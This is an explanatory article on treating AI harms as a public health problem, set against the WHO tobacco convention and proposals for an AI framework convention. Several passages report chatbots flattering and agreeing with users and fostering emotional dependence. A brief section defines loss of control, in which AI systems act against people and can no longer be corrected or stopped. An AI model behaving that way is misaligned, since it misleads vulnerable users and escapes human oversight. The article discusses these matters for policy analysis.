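# Treating AI harms as a public health problem in international agreements

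## What it means to call an AI harm a public health problem

Public health is the organised effort to prevent illness, injury and early death across whole populations. It took its modern form in the nineteenth century, and over the twentieth century health authorities extended it from infection and bad sanitation to industrial products, especially cigarettes. In 2003 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a treaty on tobacco. Researchers, campaigners and some health officials now describe certain harms from artificial intelligence (AI) as public health problems too. Under this health framing, officials would measure the harms across populations and handle them with the tools of health policy, which raises the question of how much international agreements on AI should borrow from health policy.

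### Populations, exposure and prevention

Clinical medicine treats individuals, while public health, as Cemma explains in *What's the Difference?* (2017), works on populations and looks for causes it can remove before anyone needs a doctor. The American microbiologist Charles-Edward Amory Winslow wrote the classic definition of the field in 1920. He included sanitation, infection control and medical services, along with the "social machinery" that would give everyone a standard of living good enough for health. The US Institute of Medicine defined it more briefly in 1988 as society's interest in "assuring conditions in which people can be healthy". WHO's 1948 constitution defines health itself just as broadly, as complete physical, mental and social well-being and more than the absence of disease. Under that definition loneliness and humiliation count as damage to health, so many AI harms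 easily qualify, but the definition also excludes very little.

Smoking is the textbook case of a public health problem. In Cemma's article, Alfred Sommer, a former dean of the Johns Hopkins school of public health, recalls that virtually no American women died of lung cancer in 1900. Women began to smoke after the First World War, and in greater numbers after the Second, and by 1990 lung cancer was killing more of them than breast cancer. A doctor examining one patient could not have seen this trend, which appears only in a whole country's death rates over decades.

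Geoffrey Rose's *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985) explains why the individual and population views can differ so much. The reasons one person falls ill and a neighbour does not may differ from the reasons a population has a given rate of illness. Marmot's commentary on Rose, *Economic and social determinants of disease*, imagines a population in which everyone has smoked the same amount. Smoking would explain none of the differences between people there, and a researcher who studied only that population would never identify it as a cause of cancer. A milder version of this effect appears in the first Whitehall study of British civil servants, in which age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in lung cancer mortality, yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths occurred in smokers.

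The question researchers ask affects policy. If they ask why some children in a village fall ill from dirty water and others do not, they may advise parents to boil the water. If they ask why one village has more sick children than the next, they may build a clean supply. Rose called protecting the most susceptible people the high-risk approach and controlling the causes of the overall rate of disease the population approach, which he gave priority.

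His distinction also applies to chatbots. General-purpose chatbots tend to agree with their users and flatter them, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, and no universal switch turns the tendency off. If nearly every user meets the same flattery, a study that compares users with one another may show only that people who were already lonely or depressed fare worst, and could miss the effect on everyone. A company taking the high-risk approach would try to detect users in crisis and send them to a helpline, while one taking the population approach would make the product less flattering for all users.

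In epidemiology, an exposure is contact with something that may affect health, described by its amount, duration and kind. The wider conditions that shape health are called its determinants. WHO's *Social determinants of health* (2025) covers the conditions in which people are born, work, live and grow old, and lists the digital transformation alongside climate change among the large trends for governments to manage. AI can affect these conditions even for people who have never used a chatbot. Wagner, Doerr and Schmit (2024), in *AI Governance*, give the example of a system that identifies the borrowers most likely to repay a bank loan. Such a system may widen gaps in wealth and home ownership, and those gaps affect health.

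Public health researchers use the term "commercial determinants of health" for the ways in which companies' products, marketing and political activity affect people's health. WHO's *Commercial determinants of health* includes lobbying and donations, but also vaccines and seat belts, so the term covers more than harm. *A Call for Broadening the Analysis of Corporate Political Activities* (Leão, 2025) extends it to digital companies. The paper starts with the four industries that WHO has held responsible for 19 million deaths a year (tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels) and then turns to social media. Social media platforms connect people and spread sound health information, but they also carry advertising for tobacco and alcohol and profit from whatever keeps users engaged. An AI company that sells a chatbot resembles a social media firm more than a cigarette maker, because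 its product has major uses that nobody wants to end.

### AI in health care and AI as a source of harm

"AI and health" covers two subjects. The first is the use of AI in medicine and medical research, where officials ask whether a tool is accurate, fair and properly supervised. A report on ethics review for AI-related health research, which WHO (2026) announced in September, falls under this subject. The second is the harm that AI products, medical or not, do to people's health. The health framing of AI concerns only the second.

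GAO separates purpose-built chatbots, which developers train on therapeutic techniques, from general-purpose ones that people consult about anything. As of November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised no chatbot of either type for mental health care, yet people widely use the general-purpose ones for emotional support. Medical device law handles this use awkwardly. Regulators in the United Kingdom decide whether a digital tool is a medical device mainly from the manufacturer's intended purpose and claims, though they also consider marketing and actual use. A company that promises no health benefit can therefore stay largely outside the device rules even when some of its customers treat its product as a counsellor. A health framing starts from the effect on users, so the maker's stated purpose is not decisive.

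### Diffuse harms and catastrophic risks

AI harms fall into two groups, and a public health framing applies very differently to each. One group is diffuse harms, which AI systems already cause or contribute to. These harms affect many people separately, and their full size is clear only when someone adds up the cases.

One example is emotional dependence, in which a user relies on a chatbot for comfort or company so much that it crowds out other people or becomes hard to give up. Another is bad health advice. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists, of whom 87% worried about inaccurate information from AI and 88% about the lack of clinical oversight. The poll measured practitioners' concerns and cannot show how many patients were harmed. A third example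 is deepfake abuse, in which someone uses AI to make realistic fake images of a real person, often sexual ones, to humiliate or exploit them.

AI can also worsen older health problems. *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards* tested whether publicly available image and video generators would produce material harmful to public health. Several readily produced pictures that glamorised smoking and vaping for young people or presented tanning beds as healthy. ChatGPT 4o combined good image quality with strong protection against such requests, so the paper concluded that companies' priorities, not the technology, were the obstacle to better safeguards.

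"Diffuse" describes how a harm is spread across a population. A diffuse harm can still be severe for the people affected and their families. GAO notes that people have harmed themselves in cases linked to general-purpose chatbots. Some diffuse harms start with a clear event, such as someone posting a deepfake. Others are standing conditions, which continue across many people with no single event that marks their start. Emotional dependence is usually of this kind.

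The other group consists of catastrophic risk and loss of control. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of sudden harm on a very large scale, such as mass death. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The two overlap, but a person in full command of an AI system might use it to kill a great many people, and control might slip away gradually without any sudden disaster. Neither has a series of past cases to count, as an epidemiologist counts hospital admissions, so a judgement about loss of control has to rest on tests of AI systems, reasoning about how they work and estimates of probability.

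Writers on AI and public health mostly discuss diffuse harms. Wagner and colleagues briefly acknowledge that some people see AI as an existential threat, then turn to "insidious effects on population health" such as widening inequality.

### The workshop of January 2026

The best-known statement of the health framing for AI came from an online workshop on 29 January 2026. The Delft Digital Ethics Centre at the Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands organised it with WHO's support, as an official preliminary event for that year's AI Impact Summit in India. The centre is a WHO Collaborating Centre, an outside institution that WHO has designated to help with its work on the governance of AI for health. Over 30 experts in AI, mental health, ethics and public policy took part. WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026), published on 20 March, describes the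 meeting and includes three recommendations.

The experts' first recommendation was that governments, health systems and industry recognise the use of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, as "a public mental health concern" and respond in proportion. They wanted the response to cover all generative AI, including products not intended for mental health. This scope is the most consequential part for regulation because it would remove the test of intended purpose that device law relies on.

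They also asked for AI impact assessments and monitoring to include mental health. TU Delft's *Towards Responsible AI for Mental Health & Well-being* (2026), the organisers' own account, lists social connectedness, depressive symptoms, whether a chatbot refers people in crisis to clinicians, and emotional dependence over the long term as things such monitoring might track. Finally, they recommended that developers design AI tools for mental health support together with mental health experts and people who have lived with mental illness, including young people.

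The two accounts differ slightly. TU Delft uses "risk" where WHO uses "concern", and "risk" is the stronger word because it implies that damage is at least likely enough to plan for.

Many outlets reported the recommendations as WHO's own. EMJ's *Experts Urge Global Recognition of AI as Public Mental Health Concern* (2026) credited experts in its headline, but the article said that "WHO recommended this month" the recognition of generative AI as a public mental health concern. HTN's *WHO issues three recommendations for responsible AI use in mental health* (2026) mentioned the workshop, but only below the headline. The headline of DevelopmentAid's *WHO experts warn* presented the participants as WHO's own experts. In fact, WHO supported the event, its officials spoke there, and it published the result as a departmental update. TU Delft describes the outcome as input for a roadmap meant for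 "key actors such as the WHO". WHO's member states did not vote on the recommendations, which bind no government.

WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, has gone part of the way towards calling AI harms a public health problem, speaking in his own name. In remarks of 17 May 2026, which WHO (2026) published, he called youth mental health a public health crisis with several causes, including a lack of digital safety, but did not mention AI. In July, he and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, described digital environments, from social media to generative AI, as "powerful determinants of people's health" in *Emmanuel Macron & Tedros Ghebreyesus call for a balanced precautionary approach*. WHO carried the commentary on its website as *The digital choices shaping our children's health*. Macron and Ghebreyesus conceded that the long-term effects of AI on children's relationships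 and empathy are unclear, and argued for precaution for that reason. The only role they sought for WHO was to help convene governments and influence norms and standards.

### Damage, measurement and governance

"AI is a public health problem" can mean three separate things. The damage claim is that AI systems make people ill, injure them or make them suffer more often. The measurement claim is that researchers should use public health methods to find out how much harm AI does, and to whom. The governance claim is that health institutions, such as health ministries or the WHO, should make or administer the rules for AI.

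Campaigners tend to assert the damage claim and leave the rest open. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) describes an October 2026 conference on AI and psychology where Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, which is better known for warning about catastrophic AI risk, said, "We are in a public health emergency." The phrase conveys urgency but doesn't specify which government departments should act.

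Calling an AI harm a public health problem can mean that it should be measured with the methods of epidemiology. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents AI as a determinant of health that needs study across whole populations, using methods from environmental epidemiology, the field that studies exposures such as air pollution. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) borrows from epidemiology to interpret rising counts of AI incidents of all kinds, including those unrelated to health. A researcher can therefore use these methods without believing that AI is mainly a health issue. Researchers can also measure AI's effects before anyone has shown that it does harm. The global health organisation PATH set up a commission on consumer AI and mental wellbeing because the evidence on what these tools do, and for whom, is still thin (PATH's *Consumer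 AI and Mental Wellbeing Commission*).

Wagner and colleagues come closest to making the governance claim. They warn that regulating AI without public health "would be disastrous for public health", and they cite a review of 638 voluntary AI frameworks in which none of the 78 themes focused on public health. But they call for public health experts to help write AI rules, and the regulator they have proposed elsewhere is a quasi-governmental body for AI, not a health agency.

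Someone can accept that AI products damage health and still reject the claim that health institutions should govern them. In May, Ghebreyesus called for firmer rules by comparing harmful digital products with car seats, cribs, medicine bottles and playground equipment. His comparison also illustrates this distinction, because a badly made crib can kill an infant, but governments dealt with that danger through consumer protection law, which made manufacturers responsible for safety. A legislator might likewise believe that some chatbots deepen depression in teenagers but want a product safety regulator and the courts to deal with them, reasoning that the remedy lies in software design, which health agencies have little experience of regulating. The same legislator could welcome health researchers' figures as evidence. Tobacco is the leading precedent for governing a harm through a health agency,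 since states chose the World Health Organization as the home of a binding treaty.

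## How the tobacco convention works and what it achieved

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, or tobacco convention, was the first treaty to regulate the marketing and use of a lawful consumer product to protect health. That makes it the obvious model for anyone who wants WHO to address AI products. States adopted it more than fifty years after researchers linked cigarettes to lung cancer, and researchers still disagree about how much it has reduced smoking.

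### From proof of harm to a treaty

In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a study comparing the smoking habits of lung cancer patients in London hospitals with those of patients with other diseases. Two of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the comparison group. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published similar findings in the United States that year. Because these studies asked people about their smoking after they fell ill, critics could object that sick people remember their habits differently. In 1951 Doll and Hill therefore asked British doctors how much they smoked and then tracked who died. The Royal College of Physicians in London concluded in 1962 that smoking causes lung cancer, and an expert committee advising the US Surgeon General reached the same conclusion for men in 1964.

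Richer countries began to restrict tobacco in the 1960s, and smoking there gradually declined. Meanwhile, as Burci (2020) recounts in *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, the industry merged into a few multinationals, which used the freer trade and investment of the 1990s to expand in developing countries and eastern Europe. A health ministry could restrict sales only in its own country, and trade law might limit even those rules. WHO's constitution allowed the World Health Assembly to adopt treaties, but the Assembly had never used this power. WHO had worked on tobacco since 1970, mainly through research and support for national programmes.

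Two academics, Ruth Roemer and Allyn Taylor, proposed a treaty in 1993. In 1996 the Assembly decided to pursue a framework convention, a type of treaty borrowed from environmental law that sets general duties and institutions first and leaves detailed rules to later protocols. Burci regards the choice as a compromise, since states with large tobacco interests would not have accepted strict duties at once. A 1999 World Bank report gave finance ministries a reason to go along by identifying measures that would both cut smoking and raise revenue. Gro Harlem Brundtland, then WHO's Director-General, made tobacco one of her main causes.

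The Assembly began in 1999 with a working group that did preparatory work but did not negotiate, because a number of countries hesitated to commit themselves to an unprecedented treaty based on studies by WHO's own staff. The group also gave delegates time to learn the process, since most were health ministry officials who had never written a treaty. Formal talks ran through six sessions between October 2000 and February 2003, and about 170 states took part in at least one. The first four sessions produced almost no agreed text. Health officials refused to dilute provisions they thought essential, and other delegations used the deadlock to put forward weak counterproposals. The chairman rescued the talks at the fifth session with a draft of his own, but this required several concessions to important states, including the loss of an unconditional ban on tobacco advertising.

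The Assembly adopted the convention by consensus on 21 May 2003, and it took effect on 27 February 2005, ninety days after the fortieth state formally joined. In March 2026 it had 183 parties (182 countries and the European Union), according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. According to WHO, they account for more than 90% of the world's population.

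Countries adopted the convention 53 years after Doll and Hill's first paper and 39 years after the Surgeon General's report. Most of that time passed before anyone had proposed a treaty. The convention entered into force about twelve years after Roemer and Taylor proposed it, which is fast for a treaty. Because of the long wait, the negotiators could rely on settled science. The preamble states that evidence has "unequivocally established" that tobacco causes death, disease and disability. Macron and Ghebreyesus could not make so firm a claim about generative AI and children, and argued from precaution instead.

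### What governments must do

The convention binds governments but does not directly bind tobacco companies, so its effect depends on national law. Each party must draw up a national tobacco control strategy and keep it up to date (WHO, 2003). Article 5.3 also requires parties to protect their tobacco control policies from the industry's commercial interests, a duty that no earlier health agreement had contained in this form.

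The main provisions aim to reduce demand, and some are worded more strongly than others. The wording on smoke-free places is firm, stating that a party "shall adopt and implement" measures that protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places. Within three years of joining, a party must require health warnings on packs and ban misleading descriptions such as "light" or "mild". It has five years to ban all advertising, promotion and sponsorship, though a state whose constitution rules out a complete ban may apply restrictions instead. Parties must also regulate what tobacco products contain, make manufacturers disclose it to the authorities, educate the public and help smokers quit.

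The convention's wording is weakest on tax, which tobacco researchers widely regard as the most effective single measure. In Article 6, the parties acknowledge that higher prices reduce smoking, particularly among the young. But each state keeps its sovereign right to set its own taxes, and the text says only that it "should" take its health objectives into account.

On the supply side, parties must prohibit sales to minors, promote other livelihoods for tobacco growers and workers, and mark packs so that officials can trace smuggled goods. The convention sets no limit on production. Burci explains that negotiators agreed early to focus on demand because developing countries that grew tobacco worried about their economies. Those countries also wanted guaranteed financial support for growers, but richer states refused.

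The provisions on liability were weakened in a similar way. Some negotiators hoped to reproduce internationally the lawsuits that had forced tobacco companies to pay for health damage in the United States. The final Article 19 asks parties to "consider" legislation on criminal and civil liability and to help one another with information and legal proceedings. The parties returned to the subject in Geneva in November 2025. Their decision, the WHO FCTC Conference of the Parties' *Implementation of Article 19 of the WHO FCTC on Liability* (2025), cites decisions from five earlier sessions, the first in 2010, and still leaves liability to each party within its own jurisdiction.

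Governments could take nearly all of these measures without a treaty, but Burci gives two reasons for writing them into one. Companies find it harder to argue down an agreed international benchmark in any single country. A treaty obligation also strengthens a health ministry against other ministries, because the health minister can tell the finance or agriculture department that the country has already promised to act. Tobacco policy usually fails in these disputes between ministries, since finance and agriculture ministries had long valued tobacco for its revenue, jobs and exports.

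The remaining duties concern monitoring and reporting. Parties agree to set up surveillance, meaning the routine collection and analysis of data on how many people use tobacco and with what consequences. They should fit this into their existing health statistics so that countries can compare results. Each party must also report its progress to the Conference of the Parties, the convention's governing body, starting within two years of joining.

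### The conference, its guidelines and the missing enforcement

The conference meets every two years, and each party has one vote. It may adopt protocols and amendments by a three-quarters majority if it cannot reach consensus, but a protocol binds only the states that join it separately. The Pan American Health Organization's *Global tobacco control conference concludes with decisions on environment, liability* (2025) reports that 160 parties attended the latest session. A permanent secretariat hosted by WHO prepares the meetings and gives parties technical help.

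Since 2005, the convention has developed mostly through the eight guidelines the conference has adopted. They set out in detail what a good smoke-free law or tax policy contains. They are not binding, but Burci argues that they carry unusual weight because the parties adopt them by consensus, so a court may read them as an agreed interpretation of the treaty.

The convention has produced far fewer protocols than its founders expected. By January 2020 there was one, on smuggling and other illicit trade, which the conference adopted in 2012 and which took effect in 2018. Negotiators chose the subject because it looked easy, but they spent nearly four years on it. One difficulty was designing a system for tracking cigarettes through the supply chain that did not depend on cooperation with manufacturers. In January 2020 the protocol had 58 parties, under a third of the convention's membership.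 Smuggling remains a problem even for rich members of the convention. *EU Is Failing To Stem Illegal Tobacco Trade And Rising Health Risks* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that the EU's Court of Auditors found that fragmented enforcement and uncoordinated policies are failing to stop the illegal trade in Europe.

Nobody inspects whether parties comply. The conference relies on governments' reports about themselves, and the treaty sets no fine, trade sanction or other penalty for ignoring its duties. Parties that disagree about the treaty's meaning must try to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means. They may accept compulsory arbitration in advance, but as of 2020 none had. Once a party has been in the treaty for two years, it may leave by giving a year's notice. The one strict procedural rule is that a state may not join with reservations, which would exempt it from parts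 of the treaty.

That rule mattered to the United States, whose negotiators argued that they could hardly win approval at home without reservations. The United States signed the convention on 10 May 2004 but has never ratified it, so it is not bound by the treaty (Tobacco Control Laws, 2022). It can attend the conference as an observer but cannot vote (ASH, *What is the WHO Tobacco Treaty (i.e. the FCTC)?*). Indonesia, another of the largest cigarette markets, has not joined either.

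### Whether smoking fell because of it

Since the convention took effect, the share of people who use tobacco has fallen from 29.3% in 2005 to 20.9% in 2022, according to *Changes in knowledge of the major harms of tobacco smoking* (2026). More countries have also passed tobacco control laws. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids counts at least 79 countries with comprehensive smoke-free laws, 110 countries and jurisdictions with picture warnings covering half the pack or more, and 68 countries with comprehensive advertising bans.

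Cigarette consumption per adult had been declining worldwide since about 1985, so a fall after the convention took effect in 2005 does not show that the convention caused it. Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the convention. A simple comparison of members with non-members cannot provide this estimate, because almost every country joined and attitudes to smoking changed in the same way in the few that did not.

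Gravely, Giovino and colleagues (2017), in *Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention*, studied the measures rather than the treaty itself. They examined taxes, smoke-free laws, pack warnings, advertising bans and help with quitting in 126 countries. For each country they calculated how many more of these five measures were at WHO's highest grade in 2014 than in 2007. To reach that grade, tax had to make up at least 75% of the retail price. They then compared these gains with the change in smoking prevalence between 2005 and 2015.

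Each additional measure adopted at the highest level was associated with a drop in smoking prevalence of 1.57 percentage points, or 0.94 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 1.76) after adjustment for region, income and membership of the convention. These are substantial differences, since average prevalence across the 126 countries fell by 2.55 points over the decade. The study cannot prove that the measures caused the drop. A country where opinion is turning against smoking will tend both to pass strict laws and to smoke less, and the researchers had no data on how well governments enforced their laws. Two of the seven authors worked for WHO and a third had done so when they wrote the paper, as the paper discloses.

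Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, tested whether the treaty itself had changed the number of cigarettes smoked per adult each year. They used data from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries that account for over 95% of world consumption. Their first method was an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before an event and tests whether later figures depart from it. Consumption was already falling, so they examined the change from year to year to see whether the fall sped up after 2003. They found that it did not, even when they moved the starting point to 1999, when negotiations began, or to the year the treaty became binding on each country.

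The study's second method predicted consumption after 2003 from each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development. By 2008 the average adult was smoking 150 cigarettes a year more than predicted, but the model's margin of error was so wide that it could detect only gaps of more than 364. A real reduction of a few hundred cigarettes could also have gone undetected, so the global result is weak evidence about whether the convention worked.

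The division between richer and poorer countries was clearer. Ten years after adoption, adults in high-income countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than the model predicted, while adults in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that companies facing stricter laws in rich countries may have moved their marketing and lobbying to poorer ones, in which case the convention could have harmed some of its members. They did not test this explanation. Rising incomes, which made cigarettes more affordable in poorer countries, would produce the same pattern, and so would the EU's requirement that new members adopt strict tobacco laws.

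These two studies can both be right, because strict measures can reduce smoking while a treaty that recommends them changes little if governments join and then do not act. In Gravely and colleagues' sample, 51 of the 126 countries had no measure at the highest grade in 2014, and only one had all five at that grade. *The effects of tobacco control policies on global smoking prevalence* (Flor, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the world would have had about 100 million fewer smokers if, in 2009, 155 countries had adopted the strictest bans and warnings and a high minimum price.

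The sharper conflict is with the newest evaluation, *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024), which also used interrupted time series but concluded that the treaty worked. It covered 170 countries, excluding China, and compared the ten years before each country's ratification with the ten years after. Its main outcome was smoking among people under 25, the age by which most lifelong smokers have started. Ten years after ratification, there were 24 million fewer young smokers than the earlier trend implied, a reduction of 15.5%, and 2 million more people aged 45 to 59 who had quit. In the 23 countries that had raised tobacco tax by at least ten percentage points of the retail price, the share of young people who smoked was about 22% below trend, compared with 7% in countries with smaller rises or none.

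Paraje and colleagues blame the contradiction on the earlier study's design. That study used 2003 as its main starting year, when only five countries had ratified, and drew its trend from data going back to 1970, which they consider too remote to predict smoking decades later. The first criticism is somewhat weaker because Hoffman and colleagues had also tested each country's own ratification date and found no effect.

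A stronger reason for the disagreement is the data. Hoffman and colleagues used recorded production, trade and sales, while Paraje and colleagues used estimates from the Global Burden of Disease project, which uses statistical modelling to fill in years and countries without surveys. Modelling smooths out the sudden changes that an interrupted time series is meant to detect. *Cigarette consumption estimates for 71 countries from 1970 to 2015*, which presents the 2019 study's dataset, calls modelled figures inappropriate for evaluations of this kind. Paraje and colleagues concede that smoothing may affect their estimates, but they got similar results from the 65 countries with the most surveys.

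The main estimate of 24 million is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.4 million to 47.6 million. It depends on extending a curved trend ten years past ratification, and small differences in the curve grow large over that time.

The studies also measured different things. The share of young people who smoke can fall while the remaining adult smokers smoke more, and population growth can raise the number of smokers even as their share falls. Between 1990 and 2019, prevalence dropped from 27.8% to 19.6% while the number of smokers rose from 0.99 billion to 1.14 billion, according to *A cross-national analysis of demographic variation in daily smoking across 22 countries* (2025). Even so, differences in outcome do not easily explain why the two teams found opposite patterns by income. Paraje and colleagues found the largest gains in low-income countries and a slowing decline in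 rich ones. Surveys are often scarce in poor countries, so their most striking result comes from the places where estimates depend most on modelling.

There is good evidence that strict measures reduce smoking, but much weaker evidence that the treaty sped up the worldwide decline. It plausibly had a modest effect on young people. Some of the convention's softer aims have gone badly. *Changes in knowledge of the major harms of tobacco smoking* found no overall improvement in smokers' knowledge of five diseases over two decades, although 43 of the 46 countries it covered were parties. WHO set a target of cutting smoking by 30% between 2010 and 2025. *Placing smoking prevalence in the context of tobacco control measures in Europe* (2025) projected that only the African and South-East Asian regions would meet it, and that smoking would fall by 17% in Europe.

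### Weaker instruments for formula and alcohol

WHO's members have dealt with other industries through recommendations, which take less time to agree and are not binding. In 1981 the Assembly adopted the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes by 118 votes to 1, with the United States opposed. Campaigners had accused Nestlé and other companies of pushing infant formula on mothers in poor countries, who often had only unsafe water to mix it with. Under the code, governments should stop companies from advertising formula to the public, giving mothers free samples or offering health workers inducements to promote it. Manufacturers should also follow the code's principles whether or not their governments act. The tobacco convention has no similar provision addressed directly to companies.

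By 2022, 144 of WHO's 194 member states had written at least some of the code into law, though only 32 had laws that matched it substantially. A recommendation can therefore spread almost as widely as a treaty but, like a treaty, it can also be poorly implemented.

The Global Strategy to Reduce the Harmful Use of Alcohol, which the Assembly endorsed in 2010, is less demanding than the tobacco convention. It lists policy options in ten areas, including price, opening hours, marketing and drink-driving, and each government chooses among them. It also invites alcohol producers and sellers to contribute to reducing harm, whereas the tobacco convention requires governments to guard against the industry. In 2022 the Assembly adopted an action plan to speed up the strategy's implementation. WHO estimates that average consumption fell only from 5.7 litres of pure alcohol per person in 2010 to 5.5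 litres in 2019.

Pack warnings show most plainly how the regulation of tobacco and alcohol differs. At least 110 countries and jurisdictions now require large picture warnings on cigarettes. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* (McHardy, 2021) reports that warnings on alcohol are fairly rare and often consist of small text. Part of the gap may exist because tobacco is covered by a treaty and alcohol only by recommendations. Another possible reason is that far more voters and legislators drink than smoke, and moderate drinkers see themselves as in no danger. One treaty and a few recommendations are too few cases to separate these causes.

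### Whether the treaty form mattered

Campaigners against alcohol, sugary drinks and unhealthy food often want treaties of their own. McHardy, a lawyer at the O'Neill Institute for National and Global Health Law, thinks such treaties are desirable in principle, but argues that the tobacco convention succeeded because of the national arrangements it promoted. Governments coordinated tobacco policy across ministries and kept the industry out of it, which made taxes, bans and warnings politically possible. Any country can do the same for any harmful product without a treaty. Where international support would help, the Assembly can provide it through non-binding plans with regular progress reports, as it already does for chronic diseases.

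Evidence from other products supports one of her points, that countries can adopt these measures without a treaty. Mexico introduced a tax on sugary drinks in 2014, and purchases fell by 7.6% within a year. Chile required black warning labels on unhealthy foods in 2016, and purchases of sugary drinks fell by about a quarter. No treaty covers either product. The Indonesian city of Bogor banned tobacco advertising in 2014, although Indonesia is not a party to the convention (*Impact of district-level comprehensive tobacco control on smoking among adolescent boys*, 2026). Gravely and colleagues found that a strict measure was associated with the same fall in smoking whether or not a country had joined the convention, although their comparison included only ten non-members.

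Joining does seem to make governments more likely to adopt strict measures. Between 2007 and 2014, the 116 members in Gravely and colleagues' sample added an average of about 0.8 top-grade measures each, compared with 0.4 for the ten non-members. As the researchers acknowledge, governments that already cared about tobacco may have been more willing to join. *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures* (Hiilamo and Glantz, 2021) partly addresses this problem by controlling for each country's policies before ratification, its income and its government's capacity. Countries that had been members longer were more likely to have smoking bans and picture warnings, but a country's position on tax before joining still predicted what it did afterwards. This pattern matches the treaty's text, which requires action on smoke-free places and labels but only encourages it on tax, and it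 is the best evidence that binding language made a difference.

McHardy's own examples also partly support the treaty. Uruguay required warnings covering 80% of each cigarette pack, and in 2010 Philip Morris challenged its rules under an investment treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. The arbitrators dismissed the claim in 2016, relying heavily on the convention and its guidelines as proof that the measures were reasonable. McHardy replies, correctly, that an investment treaty with an exception for health measures would have prevented the case, but Uruguay's treaty had no such exception. Uganda, her example of a country that shut the industry out of policymaking, did so in 2015 by copying Article 5.3 and its guidelines into national law. Another country could now copy Uganda's law, but its text came from the convention and had to be negotiated first.

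McHardy's claim that keeping the industry out makes the other measures possible remains largely untested. Neither Gravely and colleagues nor Hoffman and colleagues measured industry influence, and McHardy says Uganda's experience needs further study. Experience in other industries suggests governments rarely keep companies out unprompted. In a survey she cites, the NCD Alliance, a network of groups working on chronic disease, asked its national and regional affiliates about food, drink and alcohol companies. Only 7% thought their governments had adequate safeguards against even basic conflicts of interest.

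McHardy's argument about the risks and delays of negotiating a treaty is stronger. Negotiations can collapse or end in an unworkable text, and any benefit arrives years later. The convention's success may also have made a second treaty harder to win, because other industries have seen what it did to tobacco companies and have had two decades to prepare.

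## Would an AI treaty on this model work, and who would run it?

Despite these obstacles, several researchers have proposed a framework convention for AI. The most detailed plan puts catastrophic risk first, although that is the kind of AI risk least like smoking. Whether the tobacco model suits AI depends largely on which harms a treaty would cover, and the organisation that hosts the talks would strongly influence that choice.

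### How a framework convention differs from other instruments

States can deal with a shared problem in a single treaty. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, for example, itself obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept international checks on their nuclear material. A framework convention, such as the one on tobacco, leaves the details to protocols that members negotiate later. Many ordinary treaties also contain vague duties or create a conference of their members, so the legal scholars Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, treat this planned second step as what sets framework conventions apart.

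A binding regulation takes effect without each country having to ratify it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies directly in all its member states. WHO's constitution gives it a similar power. A regulation adopted by the World Health Assembly binds every member that does not opt out within a set period, and the Assembly used this power to adopt the International Health Regulations. But the constitution limits the power to five subjects, none of which clearly covers a general-purpose chatbot. They include quarantine, the naming of diseases, and the safety and labelling of medicines and "similar products" in international trade.

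A voluntary code creates no legal duty. The G7 group of rich democracies wrote one for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and companies that ignore it face no penalty.

Framework conventions appeal to states that agree a problem exists but disagree on what to do about it. They also suit a technology that changes quickly. Villalobos and Maas cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology's effects are hard to predict, and by the time they are clear the technology is hard to change. General duties let states start early and write detailed rules once they know more.

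Agreeing on general duties first and leaving specific ones to later agreements usually causes delay. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it. The tobacco convention's only protocol took effect thirteen years after the convention. The ozone treaties are the exception, since the Montreal Protocol took effect four months after its parent convention. Delay is also a problem because some governments treat the general duties as all they need to do.

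### Proposals for an AI convention

The most detailed plan is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. It proposes a convention with three aims: sharing AI's benefits worldwide, reducing global risks, and making major decisions about AI in a way that represents everyone. It sketches nine possible protocols, on subjects from access to AI tools to military use. Only one, on AI's power to persuade people and on freedom of thought, comes close to the psychological harms at the centre of the health framing. The paper recommends starting with a different protocol, on the use of AI as a weapon and on loss of control.

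That safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers. Systems that posed a negligible risk to global public safety would face no international rules, and those with a manageable risk would need a licence that met common standards. Developers could build more dangerous systems only in a joint international laboratory, which would remove the temptation to neglect safety to beat competitors. Nobody could build systems of unacceptable risk until better safeguards existed. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest looking at other hazardous industries to decide where the boundaries lie. Nuclear plants, for instance, must typically keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year.

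The protocol might create a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, the joint laboratory and a body to settle disputes. A core group of states could start, but every country would eventually have to join, because an AI system built outside the agreement could endanger people in all the member states. The tobacco convention has simpler institutions, partly because a state that ignores it harms mainly its own people.

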